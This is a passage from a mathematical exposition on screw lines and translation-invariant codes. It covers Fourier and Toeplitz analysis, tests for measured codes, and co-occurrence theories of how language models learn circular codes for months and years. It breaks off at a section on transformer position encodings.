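The third continuation repeats with period 2. For |t| ≤ 1, the Fourier series of 2|t| is

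(8/π²) · [(1 − cos πt) + (1 − cos 3πt)/9 + (1 − cos 5πt)/25 + …].

Each term is the squared chord of a circle, so this is a closed curve made of circular motions with frequencies π, 3π, 5π and so on, and radii 2/π, 2/(3π), 2/(5π) and so on. The squared radii add up to ½, so the curve lies on a sphere of radius 1/√2. The points x(t) and x(t + 1) are at opposite ends of a diameter.

| Parameter difference | Wiener spiral | Bounded curve | Closed curve |
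|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 1.41 | 0 |

The three curves agree on the arc up to a rigid motion, so no measurement there can distinguish them. Yet one has a flat spectrum, another has a continuous spectrum with a finite total squared radius, and the third has only isolated frequencies. The arc does not even determine the lowest frequency of the closed curve, which could have any period P ≥ 2, with odd multiples of 2π/P as its frequencies. Jorgensen, Pedersen and Tian (2015), in *Extensions of Positive Definite Functions*, give the period-1 version, which continues the kernel 1 − |t| from a window shorter than |t| < ½.

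The exponential kernel behaves the same way. Jorgensen and Niedzialomski start with exp(−|t|) for |t| < 1 and extend it in two ways. One extension is exp(−|t|) everywhere. The other follows the tangent line at |t| = 1 until it reaches zero at |t| = 2, and stays zero beyond that. So if the similarity between two vectors in a code fell off exponentially over the observed range, we still could not tell whether the vectors for distant values would ever become exactly perpendicular.

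These arcs are all rough, with infinite speed, but some smooth arcs have only one continuation. Jorgensen and Niedzialomski prove that if a kernel K on an interval has a continuation whose frequencies all lie below some limit L, that continuation is the only one. Apart from signs, the derivatives of K at zero are the integrals of ω², ω⁴, ω⁶ and so on against the spectral measure μ. Any other continuation has the same derivatives at zero, so its spectral measure gives the same integrals. That measure cannot have weight above L, because the integrals of high powers of ω would then be too large. Since both continuations have bounded frequencies, they equal their Taylor series everywhere and therefore coincide.

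The frequencies of the Gaussian kernel have no upper limit, but its continuation is unique too, because its derivatives at zero determine the normal distribution. It therefore has no closed continuation. Consistent with this, Jorgensen, Pedersen and Tian observed that cutting off a Gaussian at ±½ and repeating it with period 1 does not give a positive definite kernel.

### Carathéodory's theorem on Toeplitz matrices

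A code has no derivatives, since it exists only at integers, but a low dimension can take their place. Let x₁, …, xₙ have translation-invariant distances and span d dimensions. The n − 1 steps between consecutive points, sᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ, have inner products

⟨sᵢ, sⱼ⟩ = ½F(k + 1)² + ½F(k − 1)² − F(k)², where k = |i − j|,

with F(−1) = F(1). The Gram matrix of the steps is therefore a Toeplitz matrix, and its rank is d. If d < n − 1, it is singular.

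Constantin Carathéodory and Lipót Fejér found in 1911 what such matrices look like. As Yang and Xie (2016) state the theorem in *Frequency-Selective Vandermonde Decomposition of Toeplitz Matrices with Applications*, a singular positive semidefinite Toeplitz matrix of rank d can be written in exactly one way as

⟨sⱼ, sₖ⟩ = p₁e^{iω₁(j − k)} + … + p_d e^{iω_d(j − k)},

with positive weights p and distinct frequencies ω.

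Yang and Xie's proof uses a motion like T above. Since the first n − 2 steps have the same inner products as the last n − 2, a rotation U (possibly combined with a reflection) carries each step to the next, so sᵢ = Uⁱ⁻¹s₁. The eigenvalues of U are the numbers e^{iω}. The steps are real vectors, so frequencies other than 0 and π come in pairs ω and −ω with equal weights, and each pair describes motion around one circle.

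For uniqueness, take the Gram matrix of the first d + 1 steps. It is singular too, so it sends some nonzero vector v to zero. Let P be the polynomial whose coefficients are the entries of v. Multiplying the matrix by v on both sides gives

0 = p₁|P(e^{iω₁})|² + … + p_d|P(e^{iω_d})|².

None of the terms is negative, so every frequency must give a root of P, which has at most d roots. The same argument with an integral in place of the sum excludes continuous spectra.

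Summing the steps recovers the points. A circular component with steps of length ℓ comes from a circle of radius ℓ/(2 sin(ω/2)), and a constant component is a drift. An exactly invariant code with n > d + 1 is therefore a sampled helix with at most d/2 circles.

As an example, suppose that five points have squared distances 5, 16, 25 and 28 for differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The Gram matrix of the four steps has rows

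(5, 3, −1, −3)
(3, 5, 3, −1)
(−1, 3, 5, 3)
(−3, −1, 3, 5).

It sends (1, −2, 2, −1) to zero. The polynomial is 1 − 2z + 2z² − z³ = (1 − z)(1 − z + z²), with roots 1 and e^{±iπ/3}, so the code combines a drift with a circle that turns 60° per step. The first two entries give the equations c² + ℓ² = 5 and c² + ℓ²/2 = 3, so the drift speed c is 1, the circular steps have length ℓ = 2, and the radius of the circle is 2. Up to a rigid motion, the code is

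x(t) = (2 cos(πt/3), 2 sin(πt/3), t).

This determines all further distances. For example, values that differ by 6 must be exactly 6 apart.

Yang and Xie recount that Pisarenko rediscovered the theorem in the 1970s and used it to estimate the frequencies in a signal, which led to a class of methods. Engineers also use it to find the directions from which signals reach an array of sensors, the subject of *Sparse Methods for Direction-of-Arrival Estimation* (2016).

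### One point fewer

Without the fifth point, the remaining four have squared distances 5, 16 and 25 and span three dimensions, the most that four points can. Invariance fixes the distances from the next point to x₂, x₃ and x₄. Two positions in three-dimensional space have these distances, and they are mirror images in the plane through those three points.

At one position, F(4)² = 28 and the code continues as the helix. At the other, F(4)² = 25 and the code has no drift, only a circular motion of 51.3° per step and a back-and-forth motion along a line in steps of length 0.28. After six steps, the first continuation is 6 units from the start and the second is 2.25 units from it. If a fourth dimension is available, the new point can rotate from one position to the other, and F(4)² can take any value from 25 to 28.

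In general, if n points span n − 1 dimensions, exactly two continuations stay in the same space, one drifting and one bounded. The two possible maps U differ by a reflection, so one has determinant 1 and the other −1. Each map has distinct eigenvalues, and the non-real ones form pairs with product 1. In an odd number of dimensions, the map with determinant 1 has the eigenvalue 1, and the map with determinant −1 has the eigenvalue −1. In an even number, the first map has neither of these eigenvalues and the second has both. Exactly one map therefore has the eigenvalue 1, and that map produces the drift. If a code uses all the dimensions available to it, its points provide no evidence about whether it drifts.

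A finite run of integers does not necessarily determine the frequencies either. Yang and Xie show that when the Toeplitz matrix is nonsingular, one can pick any frequency, give it a suitable positive weight and then complete the decomposition. Averaging the result with its mirror image, which swaps ω and −ω, makes it valid for real vectors.

Knowing in advance which frequencies are possible can make up for a missing point. Yang and Xie also give conditions for the existence of a decomposition with all its frequencies in a chosen band. For the four points above, these conditions imply that every continuation has some frequency of at least 60° per step, and that only the helix has none above 60°. Someone who knew that the code had no frequency above 60° per step could therefore identify it from those four points.

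On the Wiener spiral, once a rule for continuing the path is chosen, the number of points in the window alone determines the frequencies. Four equally spaced points follow three perpendicular edges of a cube, with steps e₁, e₂ and e₃. If the path then repeats these steps, it drifts along a diagonal while turning 120° per step. If the next steps are −e₁, −e₂ and −e₃, the path closes after visiting six corners of the cube, and its frequencies are 60° and 180°. With five points, repeating the steps gives frequencies of 0°, 90° and 180°, and negating them gives 45° and 135°.

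A screw function connected with the Riemann zeta function, studied by Suzuki (2026) in *The Local Weil Explicit Formula and Related Structures*, behaves similarly. For |t| ≤ 2a, its values depend only on the primes up to e^{2a}. For each a, Suzuki constructs two continuations with discrete frequencies, again one with a drift and one without. The frequencies change with a, and as a grows, those of the bounded continuation converge to the heights of the zeros of the zeta function, which are the frequencies of the full screw line. Suzuki assumes the Riemann hypothesis for this convergence. L. Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, written in the proof-checking language Lean, on November 20, 2026. So fitted frequencies can be wrong for every finite window and still converge to the right ones as the window grows.

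### Frequencies at the integers

At integer values of t, circular motions with frequencies ω and ω + 2π pass through the same points. Frequency 2π − ω gives those points with the direction of rotation reversed. Engineers call this aliasing. Every frequency can therefore be reduced to one between 0 and π, which is at most half a turn per step. For instance, a period of 8/7 tokens is indistinguishable from a period of 8. This loses nothing for a code of token positions, because there is no activation at position 3.5, but it affects comparisons with continuous curves. A circle with frequency 2π contributes nothing at the integers. Circles with frequencies ω and 2π − ω merge into one, and their squared radii add.

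The closed continuation above is an extreme case. Its infinitely many frequencies are all odd multiples of π, so at the integers they reduce to π modulo 2π, and the curve alternates between two points √2 apart.

Frequency π takes up only one dimension, because sin πt is zero at every integer and cos πt alternates between 1 and −1. A code with m circles of other frequencies therefore spans 2m dimensions, plus one if it drifts and another if it has an alternating component. In an odd number of dimensions, a continuous screw line must drift, but a code may alternate instead, as the closed path around the cube does in three dimensions.

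If the frequency ω falls toward zero while the length ℓ of the circular steps stays fixed, the radius ℓ/(2 sin(ω/2)) grows without bound, and the circular motion approaches drift along a straight line.

### Codes that are only nearly invariant

Measured distances are never exactly invariant, and even a tiny error can make the matrix of steps nonsingular, so that it no longer determines the spectrum uniquely. But a nearly singular matrix still restricts the spectrum. If P is the polynomial with coefficients vⱼ, then for every spectrum compatible with a matrix A, the integral of |P|² against that spectrum equals the sum of vⱼvₖAⱼₖ over all j and k.

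In the five-point example, raising the diagonal entries from 5 to 5.01 raises this sum from 0 to 0.1. At frequency π, |P|² is 36, so the weight there can be at most 0.003 out of a total of 5.01. At 0.1 radians above π/3, |P|² is only 0.037, so the bound is 2.7, which excludes little because it is more than half the circle's weight of 4. An error of this size therefore allows very little weight far from the true frequencies, but it makes the true frequencies themselves uncertain.

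Longer runs sharpen the estimates. Over n values, two circular motions with frequencies δ apart get out of step by nδ radians. At δ = 2π/n this is a full turn, and the two sinusoids are orthogonal over the window. With 100 values, motions with periods of 20 and 16.7 make 5 and 6 turns, so they just meet this condition. As the frequencies get closer, the two circles become harder to tell from one. If their radii are equal, the best two-dimensional fit misses 50% of the variance at a separation of 2π/n, about 18% at half that separation and 0.8% at a tenth of it. A researcher could still separate the circles with exact distances, but with noisy distances would probably count only one.

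Noise especially obscures slow motions when we use steps between consecutive values. A circle of radius 1 with a period of 100 has steps of length 0.063. If each mean vector has an independent error of length 0.05, the error in a step is typically about 0.07, which is larger than the step. The differences x(t + 25) − x(t) have length 1.41 on this circle and the same typical error, and their Gram matrix is also Toeplitz. But they are zero on any circle whose period divides 25.

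### Why sinusoidal principal components prove little

A continuous spectrum can produce leading principal components that are sinusoids when plotted against the value, so finding such components does not show that a code is built from circles with those frequencies. The half-cosines of the Wiener spiral are one exact example, and the exponential kernel gives another.

Take the curve with inner products exp(−|s − t|) over a window from −L to L, and measure from the centre of its sphere. A component f(t) with variance proportional to λ satisfies

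∫ exp(−|t − s|) f(s) ds = λf(t),

where s runs over the window. Differentiating twice gives λf″ = λf − 2f, or f″ = −ω²f with ω² = 2/λ − 1. Every component is therefore an exact sinusoid, although the curve contains all frequencies. The ends of the window select the cosines with ω tan ωL = 1 and the sines with ω cot ωL = −1.

| Component | Frequency in a window of length 10 | Frequency in a window of length 20 |
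|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.807 | 0.431 |

Doubling the window roughly halves the frequencies, although the curve is the same.

Something similar happens for any invariant kernel that decays over a range much shorter than the window. Integrating K(t − s)e^{iωs} over s gives nearly a constant times e^{iωt}, except close to the ends. Every sinusoid is therefore almost a component, but the effects at the ends restrict the actual components to those that make about a whole number of half-turns across the window. A discrete Fourier transform has the same weakness more plainly, since it writes any n vectors as a sum of sinusoids whose frequencies are multiples of 2π/n.

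Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of brain activity. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) comment on a paper by Shinn and warn that the patterns such methods find can mislead even when they look simple and intuitive.

A real circle, by contrast, produces two components with the same frequency and nearly equal variances, a sine and a cosine, once the window covers several turns. Their frequency does not change when the window changes. The nearly equal variances alone are weak evidence of a circle, because neighbouring components of a continuous spectrum also have similar variances in a long window. Those components differ by only half a turn over the window's length, so they can easily be mistaken for a sine and cosine of the same frequency.

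### Tests for a measured code

These results suggest three tests, in the following order.

1. Check that distances are constant along diagonals. Compute the squared distance between every pair of vectors. For each difference k, compare the spread of the n − k values with their mean and with the spread that noise alone would cause. (To estimate the noise, split the tokens at random into two halves and compute the code from each.) Averaging along the diagonals first would make any matrix Toeplitz and hide a failure. Inner products are less suitable because they depend on the origin, and the mean of a window is usually not the centre of the circles. For the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), taken a quarter-turn apart on a circle, subtracting the mean leaves squared lengths of 1.11, 0.44 and 1.11, although the distances are perfectly invariant. A code that fails this test is not a screw line,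 though it may still be a linear image of one.

2. Find the rank of the Menger–Schoenberg matrix, which is the number of dimensions the points need. With noisy data, count the eigenvalues that stand clearly above the noise. Frequencies mean something only if this number is well below n − 1. It should also level off as the run gets longer. On a curve with a continuous spectrum, it keeps growing.

3. Change the window. Compute the frequencies from the whole run and from each half separately. The frequencies of real circles should agree to within the resolution of the shorter windows, about 4π/n, while frequencies that come from the window shift when its length changes. A stricter version fits the rigid motion T to the first half of the run, applies it repeatedly to predict the vectors in the second half, and compares them with the measured ones. This also checks the radii and the drift, and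 a slow circle that looked like a straight line in the first half will give itself away if it bends noticeably in the second.

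## Where a learned code could get its frequencies

The classification of screw lines determines the form of a code with translation-invariant distances, but not its frequencies or radii. If a language model represents the months as points spaced 30° apart on a circle, something in the training text or the network must have set that frequency of 30° per month.

The best-developed proposal is that a learned code gets its frequencies from counts of how often words appear near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) consider words that name the values of one quantity, such as months or years. They assume that how often two of these words appear near each other depends only on the distance between their values. For simple word-embedding models, they prove that the learned vectors then combine circular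 motions, and that the Fourier spectrum of this dependence sets the radii.

### From word counts to circles

A word embedding is a table with one fixed vector per word. Algorithms such as word2vec learn these vectors only from which words appear together. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding i and j in the same short window of text, and define

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

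This is zero if the two words occur independently, positive if they appear together more often than they would by chance, and always between −2 and 2. Karkada and other co-authors had shown in 2025 that word2vec approximately finds the vectors whose inner products best match M. In d dimensions, the best match uses the d largest positive eigenvalues of M. For each of these eigenvalues λ, with unit eigenvector φ, word i has the coordinate √λ·φ(i).

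The theory makes two assumptions about the words for one quantity. First, Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ·c(|xᵢ − xⱼ|), where xᵢ is the value word i names and c is some function. It follows that Mᵢⱼ = C(|xᵢ − xⱼ|), where C = 2(c − 1)/(c + 1). Second, M has no negative eigenvalues. With enough dimensions, the inner products of the vectors equal the entries of M, so evenly spaced values have a Toeplitz Gram matrix. The code is then a sampled screw line on a sphere, and by Bochner's theorem the Fourier weights of C are the squared radii of its circles.

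On a cycle of n values, the Gram matrix is circulant, which means that each row is the previous one moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round. For any C, the eigenvectors are the waves that make a whole number of turns per cycle. The wave with k turns has the eigenvalue

λₖ = Σ C(distance from 0 to m) · cos(2πkm/n), with m running from 0 to n − 1.

The length of the cycle thus fixes the possible frequencies, and C determines only how large each circle is.

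### A cycle of twelve with similarity exp(−distance/3)

Suppose that twelve months have C(d) = exp(−d/3), where d is the shorter way round the year. With q = exp(−1/3) ≈ 0.717, the sum becomes

λₖ = 1 + 2q cos(30°k) + 2q² cos(60°k) + … + 2q⁵ cos(150°k) + q⁶ cos(180°k).

| Turns per year | Eigenvalue | Dimensions | Radius | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.236 | 1 | constant offset | removed with the mean |
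| 1 | 2.028 | 2 | 0.581 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.528 | 2 | 0.297 | 15.6% |
| 3 | 0.365 | 2 | 0.247 | 10.8% |
| 4 | 0.189 | 2 | 0.177 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 0.201 | 2 | 0.183 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.109 (alternating) | 2.1% |

Once the mean is subtracted, two dimensions contain only the circle with one turn per year. Four dimensions add the circle with two turns, and the two circles together account for 75.6% of the variance. The chord between neighbouring months is 0.30 in two dimensions, 0.42 in four and 0.75 in all eleven.

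Three dimensions include only one of the second circle's two axes, so the points form a saddle, which researchers call a Pringle. This shape is not a sampled screw line, because the chords between consecutive months differ in length. If the third axis points to January's position on the second circle, the chord from January to February is 0.34 and the chord from February to March is 0.42.

In a real embedding, the months share the d dimensions with the rest of the vocabulary, so the number of circles the embedding keeps depends on how the circles' eigenvalues compare with those of every other pattern in the text.

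The eigenvalue for five turns is slightly larger than the one for four because C has a corner at distance 6, where the similarity stops falling and starts to rise. Karkada and colleagues use a version of C that also counts longer trips round the cycle, since "January" near "April" may refer to the following January or the one before. The eigenvalues of that version decrease steadily.

### What the ends of an interval change

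Years do not wrap round, so their matrix is Toeplitz but not circulant, and pure waves are no longer exact eigenvectors in general. If C(d) = exp(−d/σ), this is the exponential kernel on a window, whose components are exact sinusoids with frequencies that the ends select. Principal component analysis also subtracts the mean, which changes the cosines but not the sines. On the interval from −1 to 1, the frequencies k satisfy

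tan k = −σk for the sines,

tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines.

In the earlier example with a window of length 10 and σ = 1, centring removes the frequency 0.263, leaves 0.531 unchanged and lowers 0.807 to 0.769. The variance along each component is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), again with k measured on the interval from −1 to 1, so components with lower frequencies come first. If σ is half the length of the interval, the first three components make 1.29, 2.09 and 3.13 half-turns over the interval and account for 45%, 20% and 9% of the variance.

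The first two components trace an open loop, and the later ones add ripples. Karkada and colleagues report that the choice of first and last year makes little difference to this overall shape. That choice does change the frequencies in turns per year. The calendar fixes the frequencies for months. The kernel for years is exponential and has a continuous spectrum, so the theory predicts a density of weights over frequencies rather than a set of preferred periods.

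### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words and windows reaching 16 words in each direction. Pairs of months and pairs of years both followed an exponential closely. Predictions from the fitted exponential matched the leading components of the word embeddings for the months and for the years 1700 to 2020, with no further fitting to the embeddings themselves.

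The embeddings came from diagonalizing M, not from running word2vec. Once the counts are nearly translation-invariant, the rest follows from linear algebra, so the embeddings' agreement with the theory is mainly evidence of that near-invariance.

Language models provide a more independent test. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its activations at the last token. The months again formed a loop and the years an open, rippled curve. The activations also showed patterns outside the theory. Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, and years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had unusually similar vectors.

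The predictions were right about the frequencies and the relative sizes of the components but usually wrong about the overall scale. The scale was off because the predictions assume that M has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half of them are negative. Embeddings that use separate vectors for words and contexts reproduce |M|, which has the same eigenvectors as M but with each eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value. The months' part of |M| depends on the entire vocabulary, so counts of months alone cannot determine it or guarantee its symmetry. The researchers computed |M| and found that its entries for months and for years were also close to translation-invariant.

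### Erasing the months' own co-occurrences

If the circle depended on how often months appear together, erasing that information should destroy it. The paper's abstract describes this test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. The researchers instead set Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which makes all 144 month-month entries in M zero but leaves the counts of months with other words unchanged. Deleting the sentences would have changed those counts too.

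Vectors that reproduced the altered entries exactly would all have length zero. But in an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the erased counts. (The principal components left out "May", whose vector also reflects the verb.)

The explanation is that many other words have a season. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", for instance. Suppose that word i has its peak at time tᵢ and that its probability at time t is proportional to 1 + g(t − tᵢ), where g has mean zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is known, then averaging over the year gives

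Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) = 1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ),

where K(s) is the average of g(u)g(u + s). Translation invariance then follows from the shared season and need not be assumed for pairs of months. The Fourier coefficients of K are squares and cannot be negative, so K is a positive definite kernel, though taking the logarithm to get from this ratio to M can introduce some negative eigenvalues. With N seasonal words, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. The months account for only 144 entries however large N is, so erasing them has less and less effect.

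In a smaller test with the months' entries still erased, adding ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but adding the words "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, did not recover it.

### Symmetries other than shifts

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts to any finite group of symmetries and to continuous compact groups, such as the rotations of a sphere. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. The rigid motions that slide a screw line along itself form a group in which the order of combination does not matter, though it can in other groups.

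If every transformation in a group leaves M unchanged, and exactly one transformation takes any given word to any other, then the coordinates of the embedding are entries of the group's irreducible representations. These representations are the smallest blocks of matrices that combine in the same way as the transformations. For the twelve shifts of the months, the entries are the waves of the cyclic case.

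To study a group in which the order of operations matters, Storan and colleagues used the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. The group consists of transpositions, which move a chord up or down, and inversions, which turn major chords into minor ones. The theory predicts two circles of equal radius in the same plane, one for major chords and one for minor. In the leading plane each semitone is a 150° turn, so chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart are 30° apart and the circles follow the circle of fifths. The predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones, compared with 0.40 for randomly relabelled chords. A model with the full symmetry explained 82.2% of the variation in M with 19 parameters, while one with only transpositions explained 83.0% with 26.

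Storan and colleagues also re-examined Mistral Large 2's activations for 188 stars and constellations. Earlier researchers had found that these activations lie on a sphere. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the components should be spherical harmonics, which are the counterparts on a sphere of sines and cosines. The first degree gives the sphere itself, and higher degrees bend it into further dimensions. The harmonics appeared in order of degree in five of the seven models examined.

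The link between this structure and text is weaker. In a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, co-occurrence showed no relation to position in the sky. The researchers then selected four of 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrence counts did correlate with position. Embeddings from those books had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the true positions, against 0.22 by chance, but this selection made some agreement likely.

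### Does similarity encode distance between concepts?

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from the vectors instead of the counts. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance d, such as the number of years between two dates. They assume that each value x has its own unit vector v(x), which varies continuously with x, and that for nearby values

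⟨v(x), v(y)⟩ = g(d(x, y)²),

where g is smooth and decreasing at zero. The squared chord is then 2 − 2g(d²), which is close to −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Short chords are therefore proportional to d, and adding them up shows that the length of any path along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path between concepts. So the distance along the curve measures the distance between concepts, even when the straight chord does not.

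On an interval, the assumption makes every short stretch of the curve a screw arc. In finitely many dimensions, a screw arc extends in only one way, so the overlapping stretches must all belong to a single screw line. So if the relation holds exactly at short range, similarity depends only on distance at every range. The result about path lengths needs only constant speed, which curves can have without being screw lines, and many do. Modell and colleagues propose two tests. Plotting similarity against distance checks for a screw line, while plotting path length against distance checks only for constant speed.

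They applied both tests to the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into simpler features, to isolate the representation of years. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but |x − y| did not fit as the distance. They then tried log(2019 − year), which counts back from the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation between path length and distance was 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The code could still be a screw line with the logarithm, instead of the year, as its parameter.

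This conflicts with the translation symmetry that Karkada and colleagues found for years. Neither result is conclusive, because the models and the ranges of years differ, and Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm only after the plain scale had failed. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, ordinary distance around the calendar worked well, giving a correlation of 0.97, but only after projection onto the first few principal components.

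The two theories also make different predictions about very short distances. The exponential kernel's curve has infinite length, which Modell and colleagues' assumption rules out. Twelve months or a few hundred years are too widely spaced to reveal the difference.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

Real counts are never exactly invariant, so M is an invariant matrix plus an error. If ε is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error, then by a theorem of Hermann Weyl, each eigenvalue moves by at most ε. The plane of a circle tilts by an angle of roughly ε divided by the gap between its eigenvalue and the nearest other one. In the twelve-point example, that gap is 1.50 for the first circle and 0.16 for the second. When ε is 0.1, the first plane barely tilts, but the second can mix thoroughly with the third.

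Exact invariance makes the two eigenvalues within a plane equal, but almost any error makes them differ. The code then traces an ellipse in that plane instead of a circle, so it is only a linear image of a screw line.

Storan and colleagues' partial replication with months shows both effects. They used the sample of 17 million words, in which each month appears about 3,000 times, and kept "may" only where neighbouring words suggested the month. The first four eigenvalues were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76, where perfect symmetry would give two equal pairs. The first pair corresponds to an ellipse 17% longer than it is wide. The months were typically 31° apart in the first plane and 66° apart in the second, against predictions of 30° and 60°. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was still 0.96, but this measure ignores their lengths and is not very sensitive to stretching.

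Some departures from symmetry have obvious causes. For example, the curve of years in Karkada and colleagues' embeddings has kinks at the two world wars because many Wikipedia articles discuss them.

Word frequency alone can also produce Fourier peaks, without co-occurrence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999, which have strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They trained a model on text in which they had replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies. This removed all association between a number and the other numbers or words around it. The peaks remained, and they also appear in a list of how often each number occurs.

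The co-occurrence theory cannot explain these peaks, because it divides out word frequency. An exponential similarity would also make the wave with period 10, which turns 100 times over the range, far weaker than the slowest waves. But co-occurrence did affect the geometry. With the original text, a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector, but with the randomized text it did no better than chance. A peak at period 10 can come from a single coordinate that rises and falls with word frequency, whereas a circle needs two coordinates.

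### Quantities that no word names

A running count, such as the number of characters since the last line break, has no row in M, because no word in ordinary text stands for "37 characters so far" and so there are no co-occurrences to count. The theorems about word embeddings therefore do not apply to running counts. The results for Gemma do not cover them either, because a word or number in those prompts always names the value.

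There is some evidence that similar principles apply to vectors computed in context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a strong correlation between co-occurrence and a corpus-wide average of attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. Karkada and colleagues also point to an experiment in which the prompt was a random walk on a grid of words and the model's vectors came to resemble the grid. They suggest that the model computes co-occurrence statistics from the prompt itself. In both cases, though, the statistics are about words.

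Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, start from the predictions a model has to make rather than from co-occurrence. They treat the final-layer vector of each context and the output vector of each candidate token as free variables, and minimize the prediction error while limiting the vectors' total squared length. In prompts of the form "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?", changing Monday to Tuesday moves the probabilities of the answers forward by one day. They prove that with such cyclic targets, the best solution has circulant Gram matrices for both the contexts and the answers. They found approximately this pattern in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

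This theorem could in principle cover a character count, since no word has to name the context, but only if adding one to the value rearranged the probabilities among the candidate tokens, as it does for days of the week. A character count generally fails this condition because a line break becomes more likely as a line fills up, and no exchange of tokens turns the prediction after 20 characters into the prediction after 70. The theorem also concerns only the last layer, while a model may compute and use a count in earlier ones.

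The shape of a count's code may also depend on what later layers have to compute from it. Modell and colleagues point out that a linear readout can compute more functions of the value if the curve bends through more dimensions. To make every polynomial up to degree p available, they use a curve in p + 2 dimensions. This could explain why a network bends the code for a count, but it doesn't require translation-invariant distances or any particular frequencies.

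## Position codes in transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that ignore word order unless their designers supply it. Each layer passes information between tokens through attention. It multiplies each token's vector by two learned matrices to produce a query and a key, and the score of token j for token i is the inner product of i's query with j's key. Softmax exponentiates the scores for token i and divides each exponential by their sum, giving the weights with which the layer averages information across tokens. In models that predict the next token, a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier ones. Without this mask, reordering the tokens would reorder the outputs in the same way but not otherwise change them.

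Some designers define the position code with a formula, so its geometry follows from the classification of screw lines. Others have the model learn the code during training and must measure its invariance.

### The sinusoidal code of 2017

The first transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017, added a fixed vector to each token's embedding. In 512 dimensions, the vector for position t consists of the 256 pairs

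(sin ωₖt, cos ωₖt), with ωₖ = 10,000^(−k/256) and k = 0, 1, …, 255.

The sinusoidal position code is a screw line in normal form with no drift. It combines 256 circles of radius 1, with frequencies spaced geometrically from 1 down to about 1/10,000 and periods from 6.3 to about 61,000 tokens. The curve lies on a sphere of radius 16 around the origin, so inner products, like distances, depend only on the offset between two positions. All the frequencies are below π, so they stay distinct when the curve is sampled at the integers, but recovering them from exact distances alone would take 514 positions.

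The squared chord between positions τ apart is

F(τ)² = Σ 2(1 − cos ωₖτ).

Each frequency is about 3.7% higher than the next, which makes 256/ln 10,000 ≈ 27.8 frequencies per unit of ln ω. We can therefore replace the sum by 55.6 times the integral of (1 − cos ωτ)/ω over ω. Substituting v = ωτ gives

F(τ)² ≈ 55.6 ∫ (1 − cos v)/v dv, with v running from τ/10,000 to τ.

If τ is well below 10,000, the lower limit is practically zero. If τ is also well above 1, the integral is close to ln τ + 0.58, where 0.58 is Euler's constant, rounded. Hence

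F(τ)² ≈ 55.6(ln τ + 0.58).

| Separation τ | F(τ)² from the sum | F(τ)² from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 32 |
| 10 | 164 | 160 |
| 100 | 288 | 288 |
| 1,000 | 422 | 416 |

F(τ)² grows logarithmically because a circle that has turned many times between the two positions contributes 2 on average, while a circle that has barely moved contributes almost nothing. There are 64 circles for each factor of ten in frequency, so every tenfold increase in τ adds about 128 to F(τ)². The screw line with F(t)² = log(1 + t²) also grows logarithmically, but it has no slowest circle, so its chords grow without bound, whereas the sinusoidal code's frequencies stop at 1/10,000 and its chords stay bounded.

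The inner product of two position vectors is 256 − F(τ)²/2, so similarity falls by about 64 with each factor of ten in distance. In attention, the part of the score that comes from positions alone is instead pᵢᵀWpⱼ, where pᵢ is the vector for position i and W is the product of the query and key matrices. For this to depend only on j − i at all positions, W must keep the plane of each circle separate and only rotate and rescale within each plane, which leaves 512 free numbers out of its 262,144 entries. The score also contains products of position vectors with word vectors. Lu and Guo (2023) point out in *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* that adding position vectors to word vectors appears to break shift invariance. An exactly invariant code therefore does not guarantee invariant attention, and the network has to learn a suitable W.

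### Rotary encoding

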